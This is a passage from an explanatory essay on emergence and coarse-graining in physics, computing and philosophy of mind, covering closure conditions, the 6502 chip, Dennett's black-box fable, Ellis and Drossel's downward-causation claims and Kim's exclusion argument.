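The first grouping passes the test. LL and RR have the same probabilities of leading to "together" and "apart", and so do LR and RL. The result is a valid two-state law:

| From | to together | to apart |
|---|---|---|
| together | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| apart | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The second grouping fails because it counts LR, RL and RR all as "not full", although the chamber fills at the next step with probability 0.1 from LR or RL and never from RR. The macro table therefore can't give a single probability for going from "not full" to "full". Someone who could see only whether the chamber was full would predict better by remembering the past. The probability that it fills at the next step is 0.1 just after a molecule has left a full chamber, but about 0.059 if the chamber has not been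 full for a long time, because both molecules may by then be on the right.

Even the successful grouping depends on the symmetry between left and right. If molecules moved left more easily than right, the pair would separate at different rates from LL and from RR, so knowing only that the molecules were together would no longer be enough to predict the rate.

### Why most coarse-grainings fail

A valid grouping has to satisfy many equations at once, and there is usually no reason why it should. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld counted these equations for rows of black and white cells that all update by one rule, much like a one-dimensional Game of Life. They replaced each block of cells with a single cell. If the blocks are four cells long and the new cells have two possible colours, there are 16 choices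 to make, one for each possible block, but those choices must satisfy 8,192 equations to meet the commuting condition.

They nevertheless found coarse-grainings that worked for 240 of the 256 simplest rules. Some of these are informative. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but if a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the large black regions shrink at a steady rate. Others are nearly empty. Rule 110 is complicated enough to run any computer program, but one of its coarse-grainings records only whether a certain sequence of cells is present. The rule can never produce that sequence, so the macro description doesn't change after the first step.

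Averaging, the most natural coarse-graining, often fails too. Atay and colleagues discuss models of brain regions that calculate the average firing rate of many neurons from their average voltage. This is correct if all the voltages are equal, but not in general, because firing rate does not rise in proportion to voltage. Suppose half the neurons are just above their firing threshold and half are far below it. The average voltage is then below the threshold, so the calculated firing rate is zero even though half the neurons are firing.

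Sometimes adding a few variables solves the problem. In another example from Atay and colleagues, a hundred people belong to two communities of fifty, and each person usually copies the opinion of someone in their own community. The total number of people who hold an opinion has no law of its own, because its changes also depend on where those people live. Suppose there are fifty supporters. If they all live in one community, few people change their minds, because most meet someone who already agrees with them. If 25 live in each community, many people change their minds. Counting the supporters in each community separately does give a valid law, and it reduces about 10³⁰ micro states to 2,601 macro states.

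### Carroll and Parola's classification

Instead of defining emergence by surprise, Carroll and Parola classify cases by how the two levels are related.

| Type | Relation between the levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The commuting condition holds, and the micro theory has no separate parts | Classical positions and momenta derived from a wave function |
| 1a, direct | Each macro part consists of particular neighbouring micro parts, and a simple formula gives the map | The Earth's centre of mass |
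| 1b, incompressible | As in 1a, but the map has to list the arrangements one by one | Gliders in the Game of Life |
| 2, nonlocal | Macro things or their interactions depend on widely scattered micro parts | A treaty between countries |
| 3, augmented | The macro theory has ingredients that the micro state does not fix | Consciousness, on some theories |

Types 0, 1 and 2 are weak emergence, because the microscopic state and laws determine everything at the higher level. Type 3 is close to strong emergence. The commuting condition only has to hold approximately and within a stated domain. For example, Ehrenfest's theorem gives classical motion only for narrow wave packets.

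The difference between 1a and 1b is a matter of degree. Gliders are not a very good example of 1b, because a glider fits into a three-by-three square of cells and has few forms.

The boundary between Types 2 and 3 matters more for minds. Carroll and Parola write the law for a particle roughly as follows:

next state = (effect of its own state) + (effect of its neighbours) + σ × (extra effect)

The factor σ depends on the state of the whole system, so it might be zero in every experiment with a few particles but nonzero when atoms form a brain. In Type 2 the extra effect depends only on other particles, and in Type 3 it also depends on a new macro variable. Carroll and Parola say that current physics gives no reason to expect either type, and many reasons to doubt Type 3.

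Calling the Type 2 version weak emergence is odd, because Broad, the best-known strong emergentist, had in mind forces that appear only in certain arrangements of matter. Butterfield remarks that if physicists had found such forces, they would have studied them and called them physical. So whether this case is weak or strong depends on whether the extra law counts as part of the micro theory. The classification also has no obvious place for a conscious experience that the physical facts don't imply but that never affects a particle. Chalmers's definition would count such an experience as strongly emergent, but the new variables in Type 3 change how particles move.

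### Three kinds of closure

The commuting condition requires the present macro state to be enough to predict the next one. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) also allows the macro description to use its own past. For example, a day can be divided into morning, afternoon, evening and night, with the first two labelled "light" and the last two "dark". "Light" can be followed by either "light" or "dark", so the commuting condition fails. But two "lights" in a row are always followed by "dark", and in general the last two labels determine the next, so knowing the exact quarter of the day would not improve the prediction.

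Rosas and colleagues compare a self-contained process to a computer running the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on a and b, but not on the details of the electrons in the transistors. They define three ways a macro process can be independent of micro detail.

**Informational closure** means that micro detail does not improve predictions of the macro process:

I(macro past; macro future) = I(micro past; macro future)

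Here I is mutual information, which measures how many bits of uncertainty about one thing are removed by knowing another.

**Causal closure** means that controlling the macro state gives as much control over the macro future as is possible. (This differs from the causal closure of physics.) Rosas and colleagues define it by comparing two idealised machines. The ε-machine of a process groups possible pasts that give the same probabilities for its future, and each group is one state of the machine. The υ-machine instead groups micro pasts that give the same probabilities for the macro future. A macro process is causally closed if its ε-machine and υ-machine have matching states.

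For "together" and "apart", both machines have the same two states. For "full" and "not full", the υ-machine has three, because only the number of molecules on the left (two, one or none) matters. The ε-machine has infinitely many, one for each length of time since the chamber was last full.

**Computational closure** means that one can build the ε-machine of the macro process by merging states of the ε-machine of the micro process.

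Rosas and colleagues proved that informational and causal closure are equivalent. They also proved that both imply computational closure, provided that the macro state depends only on the present micro state. Computational closure does not imply the other two. One of their counterexamples amounts to a machine that tosses a fair coin every second but displays each result a second late. The micro state includes both the result on display and the one waiting. To someone who sees only the display, the results are random, so the ε-machine of the display has a single state. Merging all the states of the micro machine always gives a single state, so the display is computationally closed. But anyone who could look inside would know the next result in advance, so the display is not informationally closed.

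The equivalence of the first two is less surprising than their names suggest, since both compare the probabilities of macro futures given different pasts. Probabilities alone do not show what an intervention would do. For example, a barometer's reading helps predict rain, but moving the needle does not cause rain. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their causal closure guarantees control only if the micro description leaves nothing out.

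### A network that retrieves memories

One case study is the Hopfield network, a simple model of how a brain might retrieve a whole memory from part of it. Each neuron is either on (+1) or off (−1). The network stores m patterns, and p₁ⱼ is the state of neuron j in the first pattern. The strength of the connection between two neurons is the number of stored patterns in which they match minus the number in which they differ, divided by n, the number of neurons.

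The macro description has one number for each pattern. Z₁ measures how closely the network's present state resembles the first pattern, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for its exact opposite. Adding up the inputs to neuron j gives

hⱼ = Z₁p₁ⱼ + Z₂p₂ⱼ + … + Zₘpₘⱼ

A neuron's probability of being on at the next step depends only on its input, which depends on the present state only through the Zs. A network of a thousand neurons with five stored patterns has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ micro states, but its five Zs predict their own next values as well as the complete state would. The macro process is therefore closed in all three senses.

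The result is exact because the connections encode only the stored patterns. Any real brain would also have other connections, which would generally make the result inexact. Retrieval depends on how the neurons are wired, but not on which ones are on.

Their result that a magnet's energy is causally closed also depends on a special assumption, that swapping any two spins leaves the energy unchanged. This is true when every spin interacts equally with every other. On a square grid where only neighbours interact, the assumption fails and the energy is not causally closed. Two separate reversed spins have the same energy as a two-by-two block of them, since each arrangement has eight pairs of neighbours with opposite spins. But reversing one of the separate spins back removes four of those pairs, whereas no single reversal lowers the energy of the block.

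### How close is close enough

Hardly any macro description of a real system satisfies these conditions exactly. Even for water in a kettle, complete knowledge of the molecules would slightly improve a forecast of its temperature. Atay and colleagues therefore measure how far the commuting condition fails, by the largest difference between the two sides over the states of interest:

δ = max |π(φ(x)) − ψ(π(x))|

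They also measure how much information the micro state adds to a prediction made from the present macro state. For "together" and "apart", it adds no information. For "full" and "not full", it adds about 0.03 bits per step, out of 0.45 bits of uncertainty, so even the grouping that isn't self-contained is a fairly good approximation.

How small the error has to be depends on what the prediction is for, and no theorem sets a general threshold. Small errors at each step can also grow into a large error later. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a macro law that predicts the next hour very well can be useless for predicting a month ahead.

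### Which variables to choose

The conditions test a coarse-graining already chosen, but they do not provide a way to find one. There are 15 ways to sort four states into groups, and more than 50 trillion to sort twenty. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) points out that one process can also have several valid groupings. For example, the position of the first molecule follows a two-state law, just as "together" and "apart" do.

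In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore start with whatever variables an observer can measure and cares about. If the future of those variables depends on their past as well as their present, the observer adds more variables until the dependence on the past disappears. The choice of starting variables is subjective, but the system's dynamics determine which others are needed. In the two-chamber example, someone interested in whether the left chamber is full would end up counting the molecules in it.

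Shalizi and Moore also want a macro description to be efficient, meaning that a large share of its information helps to predict its future. For a cubic centimetre of argon, they estimate that the fluctuating energy contains 33.3 bits, 87 per cent of which help to predict the energy a millisecond later. The micro state contains 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them help to predict the micro state a nanosecond later. The percentages depend on these time steps, but the macro description's advantage is even larger if both use the same one.

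### Whether a closed description describes something real

Self-containment is too easy to achieve to be sufficient for existence. A description that puts every micro state into one group is perfectly self-contained, and so is one that records only random noise. Rosas and colleagues exclude such cases as trivial because their ε-machines have a single state, but this test still admits some descriptions that one might want to exclude. In a ring of cells that follows rule 150, a cell is black at the next step if an odd number of the three cells made up of itself and its two neighbours are black now. Every cell is therefore counted three times, so whether the total number of black cells is odd or even never changes. A description that records only whether the total is odd or even has its own law and a two-state ε-machine. In a ring of a thousand cells, however, it tells us almost nothing else,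 so it would be strange to say that what it describes exists in the way that water does.

McKenzie, who defines emergence by novelty, says it is unclear to him how the closures relate to emergence. The example of the two molecules suggests that closure and novelty are independent. Being together and filling the left chamber are both properties that no single molecule has, but only being together obeys a closed law. The position of the first molecule also obeys a closed law, but it is not new.

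Something can exist without being self-contained. A glider follows its simple rule only until it meets other live cells. The woman's belief about her train helps predict when she will stand up, but a stroke or a strong sedative could keep her in her chair, and no law stated only in terms of beliefs and desires would predict that. Her psychology is at best approximately self-contained, under conditions that can't be fully stated in psychological terms. Nobody can yet measure how good the approximation is, because there is no rule for telling which states of her brain count as believing that the train leaves at six.

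## Describing a running program by the flow of its electrons

Unlike with a brain, we know how a computer's physical states map to what they represent, because engineers designed the mapping. A computer is therefore a good case for comparing a complete physical description with a higher-level one.

### From a comparison to a transistor

Ellis and Drossel use the example of bubble sort, one of the simplest programs for putting a list in order. It goes through the list comparing neighbours, swaps any pair that is in the wrong order, and repeats until nothing needs swapping. The central line is:

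if A[i−1] > A[i], then swap them

Suppose the list begins 7, 3. A chip cannot execute this line as written, so a compiler (another program) first translates it into machine code, the numbers that the chip's circuits respond to. On the MOS 6502, a processor of the 1970s, the comparison takes three instructions:

| Instruction | First byte | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Load the second number | 10100101 | Copies 3 into a store called the accumulator |
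| Compare it with the first | 11000101 | Subtracts 7 from 3 and keeps a one-bit result, the carry |
| Branch if the carry is 1 | 10110000 | Skips the instructions for swapping |

The chip subtracts by adding. It reverses every bit of 7, which turns 00000111 into 11111000, and then adds this to 3 along with an extra 1:

00000011 + 11111000 + 1 = 11111100

In decimal this is 3 + 248 + 1 = 252, which fits into eight bits, so the carry out of the last column is 0. If the numbers had been in the right order, the sum would have been 7 + 252 + 1 = 260. That is too big for eight bits, so the carry would have been 1 and the chip would have skipped the swap.

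Each column of the addition has three inputs: one bit from each number and the carry from the column before. It passes on a carry of 1 if at least two of the inputs are 1. In the last column the inputs are 0, 1 and 0, so the carry is 0. Engineers can use NAND gates, whose output is 0 only if both inputs are 1, to build a circuit that follows this rule.

On a chip like the 6502, a NAND gate has two transistors in a row between its output and the ground. If both conduct, they pull the output down to about 0 volts, which counts as 0. Otherwise, the output stays near 5 volts, which counts as 1. Each transistor has a small plate, also called a gate, which a layer of oxide separates from the silicon below. The transistor conducts only when the voltage on this plate exceeds a threshold and attracts electrons to the surface of the silicon, where they form a channel for current. Charging one of these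 plates on a chip of that age took something like a million electrons.

3 is less than 7, so the carry is 0, certain transistors conduct while others do not, and the charges that represent the two numbers change places in memory.

### What a complete record would leave out

If physicists knew the complete state of the chip and everything around it, and had recorded what every electron did while the program sorted the list, they could calculate every later voltage from the state at one moment, as far as physics allows. They could also predict things the programmer could not, such as how warm the chip would get.

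Ellis and Drossel say that nobody could get bubble sort by coarse-graining the electron flows, because an algorithm is logical, not physical. Averaging the electrons' positions would certainly not reveal it. But the rule that converts voltages into bits, and bits into numbers, is also a many-to-one map. It meets the commuting condition as long as the chip works properly, because following the electrons and then reading off the list gives the same list as reading it off first and then applying the algorithm.

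The record of a single run does not show what would have happened with a different list. Physicists could work that out by changing the initial charges and calculating again, but they would need to know which charges represent the list. They would also have to repeat the calculation for each of the roughly 10²⁴ possible lists of ten numbers of this size. A programmer can cover all of these lists with one argument. Each pass moves the largest remaining number to its final place, so enough passes will sort any list.

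The record also doesn't show which other machines run the same program. Bubble sort runs on a modern phone, and a person can carry it out with playing cards. Someone with complete records of the phone and the 6502 could discover that both were running bubble sort, but only by applying a different map to each.

Abbott (2007), in *Reductionism, emergence, and levels of abstractions*, calls this kind of loss a "reductionist blind spot". He accepts that only the basic physical forces act on anything, but he argues that someone who refuses to mention programs cannot state the laws that programs obey. In his view, those laws also have consequences for the parts, which he calls "downward entailment" and offers as a replacement for downward causation.

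For example, a thousand different items can come in 1,000! orders, and k comparisons with two possible results each can distinguish at most 2ᵏ of them. Any machine that sorts the items by comparing pairs must therefore sometimes make at least 8,530 comparisons. This theorem limits what the electrons in any such machine can achieve, but it exerts no force on them. Abbott calls higher-level laws like this independent of the lower level. That is true in that the theorem doesn't depend on how the machine works, but whether a particular lump of silicon is a sorting machine still depends on its physics.

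Reductionists can accept all this. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses another defence of higher-level causes and says that even the "most orthodox reductionist" would move to higher layers of abstraction to make predictions.

### Two black boxes

In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) tells a fable about a regularity that nobody can explain by tracing electrical signals. He wrote it partly to answer critics who thought that beliefs could not cause anything if they were only patterns.

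A copper wire connects two large boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Whenever scientists press *a*, the red light flashes, and whenever they press *b*, the green light flashes. The amber light never seems to flash. The scientists try this a few billion times under all sorts of conditions and find that cutting the wire stops the effect.

The scientists guess that the signals are simple, perhaps a weak pulse for *a* and a strong one for *b*. But when they tap the wire, they find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits. Box B contains an ordinary supercomputer with an enormous program and database. They can follow any string through a few billion operations to the signal that turns on a light, and they understand every step. If they send the same string again, the same light flashes, although the steps in between usually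 differ because the computer keeps a copy of everything it receives.

Then they alter the strings. Changing even one bit almost always makes the amber light flash, and nearly all random strings make it flash too. The scientists cannot find anything the red strings have in common. To predict the colour of a new string, they have to work through box B's whole program by hand. Some theorists start to call the colours emergent properties.

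Box A turns out to contain another supercomputer, of a different make and with a different program. It reads an internal clock before composing each string, which is why the strings don't repeat. The scientists also discover that the wrong light flashes about once in a billion presses.

Finally Al and Bo, the two programmers who built the boxes, explain how they work. Each had spent years filling a database with facts, from baseball statistics to the histories of nations, and rules for deducing more. When someone presses *a*, box A picks a statement that is true according to its database, writes it in English and sends it in a standard code for letters. When someone presses *b*, it sends a false statement. Box B translates the sentence into its own language and checks it against its own database. The red light means "true", the green light means "false", and the amber light means that the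 string is not a proper English sentence, which is why changing a single bit usually turns the amber light on.

After that, anyone can produce a red string by writing "Whales don't fly", or a green one by writing "New York is the capital of Spain". Some philosophers in the story still point out that red does not exactly mean true, since Al and Bo made mistakes. Others insist that redness is really a very complicated arrangement of bits. Dennett agrees that such an arrangement must exist, but thinks no one could describe it compactly and usefully without mentioning what the strings mean.

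Box B's program is a finite rule that settles the colour of every possible string, so the physical account does cover new cases. But it does not explain why two machines with different hardware, programs and internal languages agree billions of times in a row. They agree because Al and Bo filled them with facts about the same world. Tracing the bits would not reveal this, since it concerns people and events outside the boxes. Once the scientists know it, they can also predict that a third box, built by someone else in the same way, would agree with the other two.

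The fable is a strong argument against giving up talk of meaning, but it doesn't support strong emergence, because the physical state of the boxes still determines which light flashes.

### Treating a chip like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did something similar with a real chip, the 6502. Many neuroscientists think they mainly lack data. Jonas and Kording tested this by applying standard neuroscience methods to the chip, because they had complete data on it and already knew how it worked.

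An earlier team had removed the casing from several of these chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors were connected. The resulting simulation gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used it to run the opening seconds of the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a different kind of animal behaviour.

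They started by damaging the chip, just as neuroscientists learn from damaged brains. They jammed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and jamming any of another 200 stopped two. A further 186 each stopped just one game. These transistors belong to circuits such as adders, which happen to matter for one game's opening and not for another's, but a careless researcher might have wrongly concluded that some were specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

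The other methods were also misleading:

- Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as some neurons respond to particular sights. None of the five that Jonas and Kording illustrate was directly involved in setting the brightness.
- Average activity in different regions had rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation.
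- A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which are small stores for numbers, affect the accumulator. In *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction.
- A method for summarising the activity of all the transistors at once picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both are real, but knowing about them says little about how the chip processes information.

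None of this led to the account that engineering students learn, in which transistors make up gates, gates make up adders, and adders help carry out instructions. Jonas and Kording think a better theory would have helped most, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also attributes the failure to the lack of a prior theory about which structures do which jobs.

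The study is limited because Jonas and Kording used fairly basic versions of the methods and could not control which instruction the chip was executing when they damaged it. Brains differ from processors in many ways, so the methods might work better on a brain, though Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect that.

The study's simulation contained only transistors and wires, and it ran the games. This is good evidence that the lower level determines the higher one, so the study is not evidence of a gap between transistors and programs. The analysis still failed, which shows that having all the lower-level facts is different from understanding them. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) distinguishes the two by requiring an explanation to compress the description of a system. By that standard, storing a perfect simulation of a system does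 not count as understanding it.

### Faults that the program does not predict

When a jammed transistor stopped one of the games, nobody could have found the reason in the game's code. Describing the game by its code is accurate only while the hardware works.

Engineers take great care to design logic gates so that a small stray voltage usually makes no difference. A gate treats a range of low voltages as 0 and a range of high ones as 1, and its output is close to 0 or 5 volts, well away from the threshold between the two. Errors in voltage therefore tend to disappear instead of building up.

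The protection is weaker in memory. Most computers hold each bit of working memory as a charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to rewrite every bit several times a second. Modern memory cells are so close together that using one row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. If a program uses the same row often enough between rewrites, bits in a neighbouring row can flip, even though no instruction refers to them. Attackers have used this to change data their programs had no permission to access.

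Radiation can flip bits too. When a neutron produced by cosmic rays strikes a nucleus in the silicon, the fragments knock many electrons loose, which can change the charge in a cell. Suppose this happens to the 3 in the list. In eight bits, 3 is 00000011, and if the second bit from the left flips, it becomes 01000011, which is 67. The program will then sort the list correctly and put the former 3 at the end.

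Someone who knew only the algorithm could not predict this, but the complete physical account would cover it, at least by giving its probability. Computers often store extra bits to detect and correct such errors, which makes the program-level account more reliable, though not perfectly so. Like a theory of beliefs, that account is approximately self-contained, but in its case engineers can measure how often it fails and explain why.

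### Whether programs direct electrons

Ellis and Drossel draw a much stronger conclusion from the same machine. They think that programs, although abstract, cause electrons to move as they do, and that physics alone is therefore causally incomplete.

Ellis and Drossel define causation by what would have happened had things been different. If someone loads a chess program instead of one that calculates the airflow over a wing, electrons flow differently through the same transistors. The amount a cash machine will pay out depends on an agreement between the customer and the bank, so changing the agreement changes electron flows in the bank's computers. They add that no law of physics produces the bubble sort algorithm, and that its instructions could not plausibly have come together by chance.

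They also describe a mechanism. The voltage V on a transistor's plate changes as the program runs, and it adds a term to the Hamiltonian of the electrons below:

H_V(t) = Σ eV(rᵢ, t)

The sum is over the electrons, e is the charge and rᵢ is the position of the i-th electron. Ellis and Drossel argue that because V depends on time, the usual theorems that guarantee a single outcome do not apply, and the initial state of the electrons does not determine what they will do. They accept that the micro state at any moment fixes the macro state at that moment, but deny that it always fixes later macro states. In *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020), Ellis presents the computer as a convincing case of strong emergence in Chalmers's sense.

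The claim about what would have happened otherwise is correct, but it doesn't show that physics is incomplete. Loading a different program puts different charges into memory, so the comparison is between two different physical states, and physics predicts different flows from each. An anonymous referee raised a similar objection, that some physical process accompanies every input. Ellis and Drossel agreed, but replied that the logic drives the physics, and that altering the algorithm and watching the flows change can demonstrate this. But altering the algorithm always alters the charges too, so the experiment cannot show that the algorithm contributes anything extra. Showing that would require the same charges in the same surroundings to behave differently under different programs, and nobody has reported such a case.

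Ellis (2024), in *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective*, says that a time-varying potential V(t) makes the evolution non-unitary, so the initial state no longer fixes the future. This seems to be a mistake. Unitary evolution preserves the length of every state vector, and the Schrödinger equation still does this when the Hamiltonian changes, provided that the Hamiltonian is Hermitian at each moment. For any reasonably well-behaved V(t), each initial state has exactly one future. Predicting that future requires knowing how V will change as well as the initial state of the electrons under the plate.

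Ellis and Drossel compare this with a pendulum whose length varies. If someone pulls in the string, the pendulum's initial position and speed aren't enough to predict its swing. The person pulling the string is also a physical system, though, so it would be odd to conclude that mechanics is incomplete. In the transistor, V comes from charges that other transistors put on the plate. Ellis and Drossel's basic Hamiltonian already includes the electrical force between every pair of electrons. If that Hamiltonian covers the whole chip, it includes the electrons on the plate and needs no separate term for V.

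They concede that the outcome is determined once both the program and its data are in memory, but they point out that no one could have predicted from the earlier state of the empty computer which program would be loaded. The same is true of any system that something else can enter, just as no one can predict the next car from the state of an empty road. Predicting the program would require including the programmer in the description, and predicting what an aircraft's landing computer does would require including the weather. Air turbulence may make that prediction impossible in practice, but the weather is still physical.

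Some inputs are random even in principle. Ellis and Drossel mention a program that branches according to when a radioactive atom decays. Many physicists would agree that no earlier state determines that time. But causal closure allows for chance, as long as physical causes determine the probabilities. The program also has no influence on when the atom decays.

Ellis and Drossel are also right that no law of physics produces bubble sort, but the same is true of the River Thames. Weinberg explicitly allowed for initial conditions and historical accidents in his grand reductionism, and the invention of bubble sort is one of those accidents.

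### Contextual collapse

These replies all depend on treating the chip, the programmer and everything else relevant as one large quantum system. Ellis and Drossel deny that this is possible. They hold that the surroundings of a quantum system are truly classical, so V(t) is not shorthand for the behaviour of other electrons. Their case against causal closure therefore depends on the theory of measurement in Drossel and Ellis (2018), *Contextual Wavefunction Collapse*.

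The theory is about heat baths, which are large collections of interacting particles at some temperature that give off heat radiation. Detectors and computers both contain them. Drossel and Ellis argue that no wave function describes a heat bath as a whole, and that it consists of small wave packets that obey the Schrödinger equation only over short distances and times. For electrons at room temperature, the formulas they use give limits of about 4 nanometres and 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Beyond these limits, random events keep localising the packets.

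Suppose a photon hits a light detector in a state that might free any of several electrons, or none. In ordinary decoherence theory, all these alternatives remain in the total state. Drossel and Ellis use nearly the same equations, but deny that there is a total state. In their account, the electrons' own wave function changes at random until it is trapped in one of the alternatives, and the detector then amplifies that outcome. The detector's structure determines which outcomes are possible, so the macroscopic context affects what the electrons do.

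Drossel and Ellis give three main arguments for the theory. First, nobody could prepare or measure the wave function of a heat bath, even in principle. Second, statistical physics describes the state of a heat bath with a finite number of bits, and the bath's entropy determines how many, whereas an exact wave function would need infinitely many. Third, decoherence calculations have to assume that the surroundings start in a suitably random state, which they think amounts to assuming the answer. They say it would be better to accept that heat baths are random.

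The assumption about initial states is a weakness of decoherence theory. But the other two arguments don't justify the step from what people can find out to what exists. Entropy measures how many microstates are compatible with a given macrostate, but the system may still be in a particular one of them. Similarly, a person who knows only that a shuffled pack has 52 cards shouldn't conclude that the cards are in no definite order.

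The theory is also incomplete. Drossel and Ellis say that an electron and its heat bath must affect each other, that this makes the true equation nonlinear, and that nobody has worked out a full version that includes the random element. They cite experiments on quantum systems in contact with their surroundings as support, but acknowledge that more direct tests are desirable. Those experiments also fit ordinary decoherence theory. For now there is little reason to prefer the theory to collapse theories that specify exactly how the Schrödinger equation changes.

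Even if Drossel and Ellis were right about measurement, it would not follow that algorithms have powers of their own or that abstract programs fill a gap in physics. A classical detector or voltage would affect quantum particles in a way that the Schrödinger equation does not cover. That would be a striking kind of downward causation, but the cause would still be a physical object with a certain charge and temperature. In their theory, the collapse does not depend on whether the voltage represents part of a chess move.

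### Carroll's case against downward causation

The physicist Sean Carroll, who co-wrote the classification of emergence into types, rejects downward causation altogether. In his blog post *Downward Causation*, he argues that the equations describing particles and forces form a closed set, with as many equations as unknowns. If x + y = 10 and x − y = 2, then x is 6 and y is 4. A third equation would either repeat what the first two imply or contradict them. Similarly, a higher-level influence on the particles would be either unnecessary or inconsistent with the laws of physics. Kim's argument that physical causes make mental ones redundant is closely related.

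In a later post, *Consciousness and Downward Causation*, Carroll adds that in current physics an electron responds only to the fields at its own location, whether it is in a nail, a brain or interstellar space. An electron under a transistor's plate in the 6502 will therefore respond to a given electric field in the same way whether a running program or a laboratory battery produces it. Engineers rely on this when they measure transistors one at a time and use the results to design whole chips.

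Carroll regards the question as experimental. He says that finding that electrons respond to their wider context would be the greatest discovery in physics since quantum mechanics, but that there is essentially no evidence that they do. The biologist Jerry Coyne used Carroll's argument against Ellis in a dispute about free will. He argued that the personality at the "top" consists of physical changes in the brain, so nothing at the top is free of physical law (Coyne 2020, *George Ellis responds to my criticism of his argument for free will*).

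The argument about equations does not by itself refute Drossel and Ellis, because they deny that the quantum equations are closed. Carroll's point about location also needs qualifying, because entangled particles have joint properties that separate descriptions of each location would leave out. But the law governing how those joint states change is still local and contains no term for programs. The evidence favours Carroll, because physicists have tested the known laws in great detail, while contextual collapse has no distinctive experimental support.

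Carroll calls higher-level things such as baseball and temperature real because they are useful categories for organising the large-scale world. He also accepts that a hammer's solidity causes a nail to move. But he objects when people mix two vocabularies in one sentence, for example by asking what their feelings do to their protons.

This rule seems too strict. "The list came out wrong because a neutron flipped a bit" mentions both a program and a particle, and it is a good explanation. Carroll suggests in the comments under the first post that if a description can't stand on its own, one should add to it until it can. A programmer can do this by assuming that memory errors occur at a certain rate. That is enough to estimate how often the program will fail, but an engineer explaining why it failed more often at high altitude still has to mention the neutrons.

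## Whether higher-level causes are made redundant by physical ones

The woman's colleagues might say that she stood up because she had decided to catch her train. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued from 1989 onwards that such explanations are false if a decision is anything other than a physical state. His "exclusion argument" has three premises:

- Distinctness: her decision is not the same thing as the brain state that realises it, since a different brain state could have realised the same decision.
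- Causal closure: her standing up has a sufficient physical cause, and the brain state is the obvious candidate.
- No overdetermination: effects do not routinely have two separate sufficient causes, as a death does when two bullets reach a man's heart at the same instant.

If the brain state was enough to make her stand, and her standing did not have two separate sufficient causes, then the decision did not cause her to stand. The same reasoning applies to every belief, pain and intention, which implies that mental states never cause anything physical. Philosophers call this conclusion epiphenomenalism.

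Kim's target was non-reductive physicalism, which holds that mental states are distinct from physical ones, that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, and that decisions are still causes. He thought its supporters would have to give up at least one of these claims, but he did not want people to accept that mental causes are redundant.

### Denying a premise

Reductive physicalists give up the claim that mental causes are distinct from physical ones, and Kim largely agreed with them. He proposed defining a decision by what it does and then looking for the brain state that does it. In this woman, the decision is that brain state, so there is only one cause, though in somebody else it may be a different state. Kim thought this would work for beliefs and decisions but not for the felt quality of experience, which he reluctantly concluded might have no effects.

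Donald Davidson proposed a compromise in which each particular mental event is a physical event, although no strict laws connect mental kinds with physical kinds. The woman's decision can then cause her to stand because it is an event in her brain. Kim and others objected that this does not show that its being a decision made any difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* illustrates the worry with a soprano who sings the word "shatter" and breaks a glass because of the pitch of her singing, not its meaning. Davidson answered that events have the same effects however we describe them. The soprano example suggests that this does not fully answer the objection, since it makes sense to ask which feature of her singing mattered.

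Dualists can deny closure, as Ellis and Drossel do for computers. Kim replied that they would have to say that physics can never fully explain physical events, even in principle. Most physicalists agree, and some use closure to argue that mental states must be physical because they clearly have physical effects. In *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, Ney (2022) defends this argument against Justin Tiehen's charge that it is circular at best.

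However, closure helps Kim less than it seems to. The woman's brain state was not strictly sufficient for her to stand, because the floor might have collapsed. A physical state that guaranteed what she would be doing one second later would have to include everything within 300,000 kilometres of her, since light from anywhere in that region could reach her in that time. Nobody would call that entire region the cause of her standing up. Kim can say that her brain state was sufficient in the circumstances, but her decision was also sufficient in those circumstances.

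That leaves overdetermination. *Causal Exclusion and Overdetermination* (2013) lists three reasons Kim gave for rejecting it in the mental case, and argues that all of them can be answered. The replies are fairly strong if decisions supervene on brain states:

- Kim found it implausible that every action should have two sufficient causes. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if two gunmen were behind every death, but it is no coincidence that a decision accompanies the brain state that realises it.
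- He objected that the decision would be dispensable, as each bullet is when the other would have killed the man anyway. But the brain state cannot occur without the decision.
- He argued that closure would fail in a situation where the decision occurred without its physical partner and still caused her to stand. But a decision always needs some physical realiser, which would then be the physical cause.

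Dualists cannot give these replies, because they think either the decision or the brain state could occur without the other. For everyone else, the comparison with two bullets seems a bad one. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* criticises Kim for relying heavily on overdetermination without ever analysing it precisely.

### Whether chemistry and biology would lose their causes too

The argument applies to more than minds. Eyes, catalysts and storms are also multiply realisable, so their physical realisers should make them redundant too. Jerry Fodor and Lynne Baker took this as a sign that the argument was flawed, because it implies that storms never damage houses.

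The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply, that the causal powers of storms can be questioned too, and that the real question is how higher-level properties could have effects. It seems fair to ask for an explanation, but the need for one is a poor reason to doubt that storms damage houses.

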